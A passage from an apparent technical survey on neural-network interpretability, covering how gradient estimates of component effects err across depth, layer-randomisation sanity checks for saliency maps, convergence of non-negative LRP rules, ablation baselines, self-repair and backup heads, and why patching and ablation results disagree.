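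Guided-AP can also learn the errors that recur for each component across prompts. After calibration on 50 prompts, it corrected its estimates of attention heads' average effects on new prompts without measuring any heads there. This lowered the error by 75% to 79% on facts in two Qwen models, but raised it by 52% on IOI in one of them. Biased sampling probably caused the increase. The method had measured heads on prompts where their estimates were large, and the errors on those prompts were not typical of the rest. A learned correction therefore needs checking on each new task.

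### Whether the error follows depth

The sum of curvature terms gives some reason to expect larger errors in early layers, because more nonlinear operations lie between an early component and the output. But the error need not grow steadily toward the input, because terms can have opposite signs and an operation that the patch barely affects adds almost nothing. Zhang and Wang give no error bound for the whole network, since the slopes in these products can grow or shrink from layer to layer.

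Their clearest depth profile comes from Pythia-410M on IOI and covers the quarter of heads with the largest true effects. The reliability score peaks among the task's own heads, in layers 11 to 15 of 24. If error simply accumulated on the way back from the output, the score would peak in the first layer.

This evidence is limited because the score measures curvature rather than error, and because the evidence comes from the same model and task in which the curvature term overshot badly. Across heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, the rank correlation between the score and the actual error was 0.48.

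Zhang and Wang also estimated L₃, the rate at which the curvature changes, at each depth. In GPT-2, its median falls from 0.065 in the first layer to 0.0001 in the last, as one would expect if approximations are less accurate when more layers lie between the change and the output. In Gemma-2-2B, it stays between about 0.0001 and 0.0009, apart from occasional spikes. L₃ bounds the error that remains after a correction, so these estimates don't directly show how the plain gradient's error varies with depth.

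*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, published in October 2026, compared gradient estimates with the measured effects of exact patches in two models that control robots. The researchers altered the instruction, for example by changing "left" to "right", and patched the output of each attention layer in the part of the model that generates movements. The correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 in π0.5, the latter indistinguishable from zero. GR00T's movement module has 32 layers, so a long route to the output does not by itself make the estimates inaccurate.

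The study is inconsistent about how depth affects the estimates for π0.5. In one passage they seem to get worse in later layers, but another describes the gaps as largest in early layers, such as 0, 1 and 5, and attributes this to nonlinear effects that build up on the way to the output. The passages may refer to different sets of alterations, but together they do not establish a trend in either direction.

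Reversed directions caused the worst failures. In layers 2, 3, 5 and 14, the estimates were close to zero or slightly positive, while the measured effects were clearly negative. These layers are spread through the network, but they all respond strongly to one kind of change.

The location of the computation explains the available error profiles better than distance from the output does. Errors are large where a patch affects a nonlinear operation that the task depends on, and they grow with how much the patch changes the activation. Depth matters somewhat, because few operations follow the last components, but it doesn't give a correction factor that works for every early layer. GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B have different profiles, and the Pythia-410M profile comes from a single task. Comparing layers therefore requires some exact patches in each one, including patches of components with small estimates,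 because an error shared across those components can change the layer's total.

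## Whether an explanation depends on the later layers

A gradient can give a very inaccurate estimate of the effect of changing a component, but it is calculated from every layer between that component and the output. Some backward rules produce scores that hardly depend on those later layers. The standard test is to replace the later layers' weights with random numbers and check whether the explanation changes.

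### The layer randomisation test

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced the test for explainers that draw heatmaps over images. They took a trained network and gave random weights first to the output layer, then to the top two layers, and so on down to the input. After each step they drew the heatmap again and compared it with the original. They randomised Inception v3, an image classifier, in blocks, so it took 17 steps. They also tested small networks trained on pictures of digits and clothes. A version of the test that randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others as trained gave similar results.

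A trained network no longer recognises anything once its weights are randomised. If the heatmap stays the same, it can't be showing how the trained network reached its answer.

| Explainer | Effect of randomising from the top |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes clearly |
| Grad-CAM | Changes clearly |
| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changes |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Hardly changes |
| Gradient×input, integrated gradients | The outline of the object remains, but the signed ranking of pixels is lost almost at once |

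Guided backpropagation is an ordinary backward pass that also sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU, and guided Grad-CAM multiplies the result by Grad-CAM's heatmap. Adebayo and colleagues compared the heatmaps to the output of an edge detector, which looks convincing even though it uses no model. The original result for guided backpropagation was somewhat too strong, because a bug in the code kept the heatmaps identical even when early layers were randomised. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) reported the bug in *When Explanations Lie*, but in their own runs, randomising the last layer still left the heatmap unchanged.

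The mixed result for gradient×input and integrated gradients comes from multiplying by the input. With a black baseline, a black pixel scores zero in any network, trained or random, so the shape of a white digit on a black background remains visible in the heatmap after randomisation. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, computed integrated gradients for Inception with and without this multiplier. After randomisation, the heatmaps without it were about half as similar to their originals as the heatmaps with it.

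They also ran the test on BERT, trained to classify the sentiment of movie reviews. Integrated gradients changed both with and without the multiplier, and their typical similarity to the original was close to zero. A word's score is a sum over many embedding dimensions, and the positive and negative parts largely cancel, so no outline remains. The same explainer can therefore seem to fail on images and pass on text.

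### Why rules without negative relevance converge

Sixt and colleagues found that many other backward methods fail the test, and they identified a cause for one large group. LRP's basic rule divides relevance in proportion to signed contributions, which can produce large scores that nearly cancel. The z⁺ rule avoids this by counting only positive contributions:

R(i←j) = zᵢⱼ⁺ / (Σₖ zₖⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ⁺ is the contribution of unit i to unit j in the layer above, or zero if that contribution is negative. Each upper unit thus divides its relevance into shares that are never negative and add up to 1. These shares form a matrix with one row per upper unit, and passing relevance down several layers means multiplying by one such matrix per layer.

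Take layers with two units each, and suppose that every layer has this matrix:

| | To lower unit 1 | To lower unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| From upper unit 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| From upper unit 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The explanation of a "cat" output starts with all the relevance on unit 1, or (1, 0), and the explanation of a "dog" output starts with all of it on unit 2, or (0, 1). One layer down, the relevance is (0.6, 0.4) for "cat" and (0.3, 0.7) for "dog".

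| Layers passed | Explaining "cat" | Explaining "dog" | Difference in unit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.3, 0.7) | 0.3 |
| 2 | (0.48, 0.52) | (0.39, 0.61) | 0.09 |
| 3 | (0.444, 0.556) | (0.417, 0.583) | 0.027 |
| 5 | (0.430, 0.570) | (0.428, 0.572) | 0.002 |

The difference between the two explanations is multiplied by 0.3 at each layer, and both approach (3/7, 4/7). Relevance is conserved, since every vector in the table adds up to 1, so checking the totals would not reveal that the scores five layers down are practically the same for either class.

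The product of the matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which maps every starting vector to the same direction, so only the length of the result depends on the starting vector. Sixt and colleagues prove that an infinite product of non-negative matrices converges to rank one if the matrices approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. The second condition excludes, for example, a layer in which each unit passes all its relevance to a different unit below, so that relevance from different units never mixes. A real network has a finite number of layers, but convergence can be fast. In simulations with layer sizes modelled on VGG-16, an image classifier without residual connections, products of random non-negative matrices converged to the limit of the computer's precision after seven layers.

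The shares depend on the activations, so two photographs still get different heatmaps. The problem is easy to overlook partly because each heatmap fits its photograph, even though it would have looked much the same for another class.

Negative shares can prevent convergence. If the rows are (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5), which also each add up to 1, the difference between the two explanations doubles at each layer and is 32 times as large after five. This keeps the classes apart but produces large scores with opposite signs.

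Residual connections slow the convergence but don't necessarily stop it. If half of the relevance in the cat-and-dog example bypassed each layer, each layer would multiply the difference by 0.65 instead of 0.3. About 12% of the difference would remain after five layers and 0.2% after fifteen.

### Which methods converged

Sixt and colleagues measured convergence directly, without randomising any weights. They placed two random relevance vectors at a late layer, passed both down using the explainer's own rule, and calculated the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. They did this for 200 images on a six-layer network, VGG-16, and ResNet-50.

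| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| LRP with the z⁺ rule, deep Taylor decomposition, Excitation Backpropagation | Converge, as the theorem predicts |
| LRP that weights positive contributions by 2 and negative ones by 1 | Converges |
| LRP with weights of 5 and 4 | Converges less on VGG-16, but its heatmaps are noisy |
| PatternNet, PatternAttribution | Converge; the argument for PatternAttribution is partly empirical |
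| Guided backpropagation, Deconv, RectGrad | Fail too, but for a different reason |
| LRP-0, DeepLIFT | Do not converge |

Among the converging methods, the similarity generally reached at least 0.99. For the z⁺ rule, the median exceeded 0.999999 even in the six-layer network.

They also ran each explainer on a random class instead of the correct one, and measured how similar the two heatmaps were with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares images patch by patch and equals 1 when they are identical. SSIM was very close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. For one photograph that VGG-16 could classify as either a Persian cat or a King Charles spaniel, the z⁺ heatmaps for the two classes were almost indistinguishable.

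Like gradient×input, LRP-0 keeps the signs of contributions, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. DeepLIFT compares each activation with its value on a reference input. It tracks positive and negative relevance separately but converts each into the other when it passes through a negative weight. When Sixt and colleagues removed this conversion, DeepLIFT converged too, which is good evidence that negative relevance is what prevents convergence.

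A common compromise uses LRP-0 in the final dense layers and a mostly positive rule in the convolutional layers below. On VGG-16, randomisation then changed how bright each region of the heatmap was, but not the details within regions, because convergence began where the positive rule started. On ResNet-50, the compromise did not solve the problem.

Guided backpropagation needs a separate explanation because it zeroes negative gradients, which makes the backward pass nonlinear rather than a product of fixed matrices. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, propose one that covers both groups. A ReLU unit is active only if its weights point to the same side as the input, so if a rule adds up the weights of active units and discards negative terms, the sum tends to point toward the input. They prove that in a wide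 network with one hidden layer and random weights, the result is approximately a copy of the input. Their theory and Sixt and colleagues' theorem describe different limits, but in both, the failure comes from discarding negative terms.

The problem has reappeared in newer methods such as SplitLRP, which separates a network into parts with non-negative weights. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that randomising the last layers of VGG-16 produced a SplitLRP heatmap with a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the original. The paper attributes this to the non-negative matrices, although it describes the mechanism as exploding gradients that swamp any change in the final layers.

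### How much a faithful explanation should change

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2023) reports that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP do badly in the randomisation test, but clearly beat the gradient, gradient×input and integrated gradients in a test that blurs the highest-scored regions of an image and measures how far the prediction falls. Binder and colleagues accept that explanations should depend on a network's weights, but object that randomising from the top leaves much of the network's behaviour in place, so a faithful explanation should stay partly the same.

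The lower layers keep what they learned when the later layers are randomized. If they don't respond to a patch of grass, no classifier built on them can respond to it either, so the patch should score zero both before and after randomization. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose one group of units is ten times as active as another group of the same size, and both feed a unit through random weights. By Binder and colleagues' theorem, the chance that the weaker group makes the larger positive contribution is at most about 3%.

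Skip connections preserve even more. In the two-block example from the section on residual connections, the output of 6 was the sum of four paths. Randomising the second block changes the two paths through it but not the other two, which together contribute 2 units. Binder and colleagues saw this in ResNet-34, where randomising a layer in one late block left the class scores strongly correlated with the originals, so it was correct that the heatmap hardly changed either.

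This is a convincing reason not to require heatmaps to change completely, especially when only a few layers are random. But it doesn't justify the z⁺ rule's results, because the cat and the spaniel were explained in the same trained network, with no randomized weights. Strong activations would appear in both heatmaps, but the two class scores weight them differently, so faithful heatmaps should differ more than slightly.

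The contradiction with the blurring test may also be smaller than it looks, because most photographs in these datasets show a single object. A heatmap that highlights the object will do well on a test that blurs the highest-ranked regions of the image, even if the heatmap would be the same for any class.

### Noise and the choice of similarity measure

The randomisation test can also reward the wrong explainers. SSIM contains the factor

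(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of two heatmap patches, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If an explainer ignored the model and returned fresh random numbers each time, the covariance would be about zero and so would this factor. Low similarity counts as success, so the random explainer would get an almost perfect score. Binder and colleagues point out that gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which gives gradient methods an unearned advantage.

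In *A Note about* (2018), a reply to an early version of Adebayo and colleagues' work, Sundararajan and Taly showed that integrated gradients pass the test if one compares signed scores instead of absolute values. Adebayo and colleagues then reported both comparisons, which is why their final paper describes a mixed result.

Cosine similarity has the opposite weakness to SSIM and can be high even when heatmaps disagree. For example, the scores (10, 11, 12) and (12, 11, 10) rank three patches in opposite orders but have a cosine similarity of 0.99. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a similar case for a vision transformer that produces its own explanations. After full randomisation, the cosine similarity to the original heatmap was 0.963, so the explainer fails by that measure. It passes by rank correlation, which was negative, and by the overlap between the top tenths of patches, which was 0.109,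 close to the 0.10 expected by chance.

*Playing the network backward* (2026) omits SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' criticism and reports two other measures, one of them the rank correlation of absolute scores. This solves only part of the problem, because random numbers also bring a rank correlation close to zero and taking absolute values discards the signs.

### Objections about the task

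Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images can cause an explanation method to fail a sanity check. If an image shows only a digit on an empty background, the digit is the only thing to highlight, so a trained network and a random one may get the same heatmap for good reason.

Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which the right answer is known and differs from what a random network would highlight. In one task, each image contained a digit and sometimes an added shape. One network learned to name the digit and another to identify the shape. In a second task, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object in the trained networks, and their heatmaps differed from those of random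 networks. They conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer the gradient.

Their experiments show that guided backpropagation depends on training, but not that it depends on the later layers. The digit network and the shape network were trained separately, so their early layers could differ too, and an explainer that used only those layers could still produce different heatmaps for the two networks. The evidence also consists of example heatmaps rather than measured similarities. To test the later layers, one could compare explanations for "espresso" and "baboon" from a single trained network.

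### Revised tests since 2024

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose two replacements. Smooth MPRT (MPRT stands for model parameter randomisation test) averages each explanation over about 50 slightly noisy copies of the input before comparing it, which removes much of the gradient's noise. Efficient MPRT drops the comparison of heatmaps. It sorts the scores of each explanation into bins, calculates the entropy ξ of the resulting histogram, and measures how much this rises when the whole network becomes random:

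(ξ after − ξ before) / ξ before

A larger rise counts as better, on the assumption that a random network should have a more disorderly explanation.

Smoothing made the gradient methods look worse and barely affected guided backpropagation or the z⁺ rule. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so noise accounts for only a small part of that gap. The entropy test changed the rankings much more and placed guided backpropagation above the plain gradient.

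Hedström and colleagues also checked how reliable each test is by making small changes that should not affect its results and large ones that should. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the averages over their 16 settings were 0.61 for the original test, 0.62 for the smooth version and 0.65 for the entropy version. The original was never the best, but the other two improved on it only slightly. Random scores, which should always come last in the entropy test, sometimes beat LRP or Grad-CAM by a small margin.

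The revisions also make the tests less informative about later layers. Hedström and colleagues randomise the layers from the input upward or all at once, to avoid the preserved activations that Binder and colleagues describe. An explainer that used only the first few layers would then change at the first step and pass. All ten explainers that Hedström and colleagues tested changed to some degree, including those that Sixt and colleagues had found nearly independent of the output class.

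### Randomised transformers

Recent studies have applied the test to vision transformers, mostly as one check among several. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised the weights of a transformer designed to show the contribution of each image patch, starting from the last layers, and found that the resulting heatmaps had low similarity to the originals. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) compared models of different sizes on photographs of pets. With four explainers, heatmaps changed more for ViT-B/16 than for the larger ViT-L/16, while with integrated gradients they changed about equally for both. For ResNets and DenseNets, heatmaps usually changed more for the deeper model, so greater depth doesn't consistently make explanations less sensitive to a network's weights.

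In *qZACH-ViT*, RISE heatmaps also kept a cosine similarity close to 1 after randomisation. RISE covers random parts of the image and never uses a backward pass, so convergence cannot be the cause here. More likely, smooth, non-negative heatmaps always have a high cosine similarity.

The theorem doesn't predict convergence for CP-LRP or relevance patching, the LRP methods for language models discussed earlier, because both allow negative relevance. These transformer studies score image patches, so they don't show how much the scores of attention heads or neurons depend on later layers.

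### What passing or failing shows

Passing a randomisation test shows very little about faithfulness. An explainer that reversed the sign of every correct score would pass, because its scores would change whenever the correct ones did. The plain gradient also passes, although it misses most of the effect of a nearly closed gate. Sarpong and Commey call the tests necessary but not sufficient, and Binder and colleagues recommend using them only to check whether the weights affect the explanation at all, never to rank explainers.

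Failing can show more, depending on how the explainer fails. If its explanations stay very similar after a few top layers are randomised, that is weak evidence against it, because the network's behaviour may not have changed much either. Near-identical scores for different classes in one trained network are strong evidence that the explainer can't show why the network predicted one class over another. Such an explainer may still be useful for other questions. Sixt and colleagues mention brain scans of Alzheimer's patients, where local features are enough to predict the disease and the data contain little conflicting evidence.

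Convergence causes an error in dividing credit that grows toward the input. Near the output, a converging rule still assigns different relevance for different classes. Many layers closer to the input, it divides the same total among the units in nearly the same way, whichever output is being explained. A researcher could detect this without randomising anything, by explaining two different outputs and comparing the scores layer by layer.

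## Ablation as a yardstick, and where it disagrees with gradients

Randomisation tests can expose an explainer that ignores the later layers, but they can't show whether a score of 3 should have been 1. To check that, researchers usually compare a component's score with the effect of ablating it. That effect depends on which value replaces the component's output and on whether other parts of the network can perform the same function.

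### Zero, the mean or another prompt's value

The usual replacements are zero, the component's average over many inputs, and its value on another input picked at random, which researchers call resampling. If everything downstream is linear, the effect of the ablation is

slope · (actual value − replacement)

Suppose a component averages 10 across prompts and has a value of 10.5 on the current one, and the output's gradient with respect to it is a constant 1. Zero ablation gives an effect of 10.5, which includes the constant amount the component adds on every prompt. Mean ablation gives 0.5 because it counts only the difference from the average. Gradient×input also gives 10.5, so it matches zero ablation exactly but is 21 times the mean ablation effect. A gradient score therefore needs the same reference value as the ablation used to check it.

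The mean may also be a value that the component never takes. For example, a head might write +1 when it finds "he" and −1 when it finds "she", equally often, and a later neuron might square this number to detect that a pronoun is present. The neuron's value is then 1 on every prompt. Replacing the head's output with its mean, 0, changes the neuron's value to 0. Resampling leaves it at 1, because +1 and −1 have the same square. Mean ablation therefore credits the head with detecting a pronoun, while resampling credits it only with identifying which one.

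Resampling keeps each component within its normal range but makes the results noisier. When McGrath and colleagues resampled layers in Chinchilla, the replacements removed almost all of the ablated layer's direct effect on average, though the results for single replacements varied a lot.

Kim (2026), in *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, compared zero and mean ablation layer by layer. Most of the models have two stacks of layers with separate weights. The state stack stores the context, and the prediction stack attends to it and outputs the next token. In the Two-tower design, each prediction layer reads the state layer at its own depth, while in the Sequential design, every prediction layer reads the last state layer. The table shows how closely the state-layer rankings from the two kinds of ablation matched, and how much the loss rose when Kim ablated the first state layer.

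| Model | Rank correlation, zero and mean | First layer, zero | First layer, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weights, 12 layers | 0.97 | 3.45 | 0.80 |
| Two-tower, 12 + 12 layers | 0.97 | 4.59 | 8.33 |
| Sequential, 12 + 12 layers | 0.89 | 3.85 | 6.16 |
| Two-tower, 6 + 6 layers | 0.97 | 5.71 | 6.60 |
| Sequential, 6 + 6 layers | 1.00 | 3.79 | 4.03 |

The rankings of prediction layers are fairly stable, with rank correlations from 0.86 to 0.98, but the sizes of the effects are not. Mean ablation did more damage than zero ablation to the first state layer in four of the five models, although it is often supposed to be gentler. Kim attributes this to the mean removing what differs between positions and also injecting a nonzero vector.

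The training run can affect the result more than the choice of replacement does. In the larger Sequential model, zeroing the last state layer raised the loss by 2.26 in one run and by 0.56 in another with a different random seed. Mean ablation raised it by 2.38 and 0.71 in the same two runs. Kim measured whole layers and average loss, and did not try resampling, so the steady rankings may not extend to single heads on a narrow task.

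### Depth profiles from removing layers

Early layers often look the most important when whole layers are removed from trained models. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, studied Falcon-H1-0.5B, a language model whose 36 blocks each run an attention path and a state-space path in parallel. They zeroed one of the two paths throughout the early, middle or late third of the network and measured accuracy on general knowledge (MMLU), science questions (ARC-Challenge) and arithmetic word problems (GSM8K).

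| Path removed | Third | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 56.8% | 73.6% | 40% |
| State-space | Early | 25.5% | 29.4% | 2% |
| State-space | Middle | 45.4% | 59.2% | 28% |
| State-space | Late | 53.8% | 67.6% | 16% |
| Attention | Early | 27.8% | 24.4% | 4% |
| Attention | Middle | 44.1% | 55.5% | 0% |
| Attention | Late | 55.3% | 65.9% | 26% |

On the two multiple-choice tests, removing layers did steadily less damage from the early third to the late third. Removing either path from the early third left MMLU accuracy near the roughly 25% expected from guessing, so nearly all of the model's ability on that test was gone and the two early results can hardly be compared. On arithmetic, removing the middle attention layers did the most damage, and removing the late state-space layers did more than removing the middle ones. The ablated models were tested on only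 50 arithmetic problems, compared with 100 for the intact model, but the results suggest that no single depth profile fits every task.

Borobia and colleagues got a different profile from a score closer to a direct effect, which compares the next-token probabilities decoded from the residual stream with and without a component's output. For the state-space path, the difference was largest in late layers, such as layer 30, even though removing that path from the last third of the layers did little damage on the multiple-choice tests. Across components, the correlation between this difference and the loss of accuracy was −0.005.

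A single layer can also dominate the result of removing a group of layers. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has 24 layers, removing the six ordinary attention layers raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 7.6 to 625. Removing six random layers raised it to 41,154 on average over five trials. Borobia and colleagues read this as a sign that removing the attention layers is less harmful than removing arbitrary ones, though they warn about the variance. One of the random trials removed the model's first layer and reached 204,370. The other four averaged 350, which is less harmful than removing the attention layers.

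Wietrzykowski (2026), in *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models*, found a more uneven profile in SmolLM2-135M, which has 30 layers. He replaced each layer's weights with the average of the weights just below and above it. These are the increases in perplexity, with layers counted from zero:

| Layers | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2,737% |
| 2–7 | 8% to 186% |
| 8 | 2,396% |
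| 9 | 378% |
| 10 | 9,871% |
| 11 | 63,419% |
| 12–22 | −1% to 28% |
| 23–28 | 19% to 212% |

This replacement tests whether a layer is interchangeable with its neighbours, not what the model loses without it. The paper lists the first and last layers as having no effect, but neither has two neighbours, so those zeros are probably not measurements. When Wietrzykowski added random noise to one layer's weights, the last layer was the second most sensitive of the 13 he tested, with perplexity rising from 22.6 to 1,289. Layer 11 was again the most sensitive, at 4,323. The test text was only ten sentences, so the small differences between the other layers mean little.

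Removing early layers can do a lot of damage even if they contribute little to the output directly, because every layer above them was trained on their outputs. Kim's models make it possible to test these two roles separately. In the larger Two-tower model, removing early state layers did the most damage, as in Falcon-H1. Kim then kept all the layers but limited which ones the prediction stack could read. Restricting it to the early state layers raised the loss 2.5 to 5.4 times as much as restricting it to a similar number of late ones, so the early layers mattered mainly as input to the later state layers.

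Removing a component after training is also weak evidence of whether the model needed anything at that depth. In *Layerwise Importance Analysis of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformer-based Language Models*, Ikeda, Yano and colleagues (2025) trained models of 12, 24 or 40 layers from scratch with feed-forward layers in only some of the blocks, widening those layers to keep the number of parameters the same. Models with feed-forward layers only in the middle 70% of the network did better than the standard design on several tasks. When only 10% to 30% of the blocks had feed-forward layers, perplexity on Wikipedia text was 1.6% to 19% worse than in the standard design.

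In the 12- and 24-layer models that kept 70% to 90% of their feed-forward layers, it was usually better to omit the rest near the input than near the output. Removing layers from a trained model tends to suggest the opposite. A network trained without early feed-forward layers can learn to do their work elsewhere, but a network that loses them after training has no chance to adjust.

### Two copies, either of which is dispensable

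Some of the adjustment happens without any training, because other components respond as soon as one is missing. Take an input signal x = 1 and two components, A and B, either of which can supply the signal to the output y. Here are three ways to wire them:

- Both active: A = x, B = x, y = min(A + B, 1)
- Delayed backup: A = x, B = ReLU(x − 2A), y = A + B
- Immediate backup: A = x, B = x − A, y = A + B

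The output is 1 in all three. The table shows how far it drops after removing A, B or both, and the credit gradient×input gives each component.

| Wiring | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Gradient×input, A | Gradient×input, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both active | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Delayed backup | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Immediate backup | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

B adds nothing while A is present but compensates fully when A is removed, so ablating either one alone leaves the output unchanged. Single ablations therefore make both components look unimportant, although the output depends entirely on the pair.

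The gradient has the same error when both components are active, because their sum of 2 is well above the cap of 1 and a small change in either has no effect. The error also occurs with an immediate backup, where every small fall in A produces an equal rise in B. The gradient is correct with a delayed backup, because B stays at zero until A has fallen by half. A small change in A therefore reaches the output in full, and A gets credit for the unit it supplied.

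Averaging the slope brings the error back in that case. As A rises from 0 to 1, with B free to respond, the slope is −1 for the first half and 1 for the second, so the average is 0, the same as the ablation result. Integrated gradients computed for one component at a time therefore do not fix this error, though they fix many of the errors caused by curvature. When a plain gradient and an ablation disagree about a component with a backup, the gradient may more accurately reflect what happened in the original run.

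### Self-repair in trained models

McGrath and colleagues named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. To measure it, they recorded what each layer added directly to the answer's logit before and after ablating one layer, then summed the changes in later layers. They did this for each of Chinchilla's 32 layers on 1,209 factual prompts.

Self-repair distorts comparisons across depth by making middle layers look weaker under ablation than they are. When an attention layer in the middle of the network was ablated, the rest of the network restored about 70% of the lost logit, so a layer that contributes 1 unit directly would seem to contribute only about 0.3. At layer 23, the size of the layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the compensation. The relationship was not as close in early layers, because they had almost no direct effect to restore.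 The last layers have few layers after them that could compensate.

The source of the compensation also changed with depth. When McGrath and colleagues ablated earlier attention layers, later attention layers accounted for much more of the compensation. By layer 23, nearly all of it came from MLPs that normally lower the answer's logit and lowered it less once the ablated layer no longer raised it. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units, so dropout cannot explain why it learned to compensate.

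In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda pointed to two mechanisms. One is this weakening of components that normally erase, which they call anti-erasure, and the other is the final normalisation layer. Suppose the final stream is (4, 3), where the first number supports the answer, and one head wrote (2, 1) of it. Dividing by the length of 5 gives the answer a logit of 0.8. If the length stayed at 5, removing the head would lower the logit by 0.4. But the remaining stream, (2, 2), has a length of only 2.83, so the logit is 0.71 and the drop is 0.09. Normalisation has offset more than three quarters of the 0.4 drop without any other component changing what it writes.

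The best-documented backups are in GPT-2 Small, on IOI prompts about who gave a drink to whom. Three attention heads, the name movers, write the correct name, and eight other heads can stand in for them. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three name movers, and the correct name's lead over the wrong one fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The eight backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they removed the name movers but held the backups at their original outputs, the lead fell by a further 0.57.

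Their method finds such backups by ablating each head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set of primary components:

growth = (size of effect with the primary set removed) − (size of effect with it present)

In the two-copy network, removing B has no effect while A is present and an effect of 1 once A is gone, so B's growth is 1. Removing an irrelevant component has no effect in either case. Gong and colleagues prove that no score based only on a component's activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model can always distinguish a component like B from an irrelevant one.

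They tested how well different rankings separated the eight backup heads from the other 133. Each ranking's score is the chance that it places a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Ranking | State of the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | Intact | 0.603 |
| Attribution patching | Intact | 0.650 |
| EAP-IG | Intact | 0.581 |
| AtP* with GradDrop | Intact | 0.665 |
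| Gradient | Name movers removed | 0.767 |
| Growth in ablation effect | Both | 0.941 |
| Growth in AtP* estimate | Both | 0.938 |

The gradient estimate does as well as real ablation once it also compares the model with and without the removed heads, so the earlier failures came from using only the intact model. The result also depended on which heads were removed. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage at similar depths, the backup heads ranked slightly worse than chance.

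Normalisation contributed only a little. With the divisors frozen, the backups kept about 80% of their growth, and the separation improved to 0.983 because other heads no longer appeared to grow. The evidence is weaker beyond these well-studied heads. In twelve tests of four mechanisms, growth agreed in sign with a separate measure of repair eleven times, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The method also needs a primary set to start from, and self-repair makes that set hard to find by single ablations.

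### Enough to flip the answer, but not needed to keep it

Patching and ablation can disagree even in a network with no self-repair at all. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves this for a model in which several components add their contributions to a decision score s. The answer is "yes" when s is positive and "no" when it is negative. Let component i contribute cᵢ(x) on input x. Take a donor input A with the answer "yes" and a receiver input B with the answer "no". On the receiver, the two interventions change s by

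patching: cᵢ(A) − cᵢ(B)

ablation: −cᵢ(B)

Patching depends on the contrast between the two inputs, while ablation depends only on the component's level on the receiver. Neither number limits the other. Khemais's construction works with any number of components from two upwards. With two, each contributes 1 on the donor and −0.5 on the receiver:

| Run | First component | Second component | Score | Answer |
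|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor | 1 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| Receiver | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | no |
| Receiver, one component patched | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| Receiver, one component ablated | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | no |

Patching either component flips the answer, which makes that component look decisive, but ablating either one leaves the answer unchanged, which makes it look dispensable. A patch in the other direction, from the receiver into the donor run, would not flip the answer, because 1 − 0.5 is still positive.

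The score here is a plain sum, so the gradient is exact for both interventions. Multiplying it by the contrast gives the patching effect of 1.5, and multiplying it by the receiver's value gives the −0.5 that ablation removes. Anyone who checks attribution-patching scores against zero ablation will therefore find a large disagreement, even though the gradient is exact.

Khemais also trained small transformers on a memory task. Each sequence lists pairs of keys and values, followed by a marker and one more token. The marker indicates the token's format, which is either the key to look up or a fixed substitute that the network must first translate back. In one network, patching the output of the first feed-forward layer flipped 85% of the answers. Ablating the same site by removing from its weights the directions that differ between the two formats still left 57% of the receiver-format answers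 correct.

Ablating a second component can reverse the effect of ablating the first. In another of these networks, ablating one head made the network translate tokens that needed no translation, in 93% of the test cases for that error. When the feed-forward layer of the same block was ablated as well, the network instead failed to translate 98% of the tokens that did need it. This is partly because the feed-forward layer takes the head's output as input, so ablating the head also changes what that layer does. Across 39 combinations of ablated components, the additive model predicted the answers less accurately when this interaction was larger, with a rank correlation of −0.83.

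### Removing the sound or the picture

The same problems arise when one removes an entire input. Cascone and colleagues checked MALT, their method for dividing a word's logit among video, audio and text, by replacing the audio with silence or the video with black frames. They kept the caption fixed and computed the scores again, which shows where credit moved as well as how far the logit changed. These are the average changes for Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, for words that name the source of a sound, such as "baby":

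| Source of credit | After silencing the audio | After blacking out the video |
|---|---|---|
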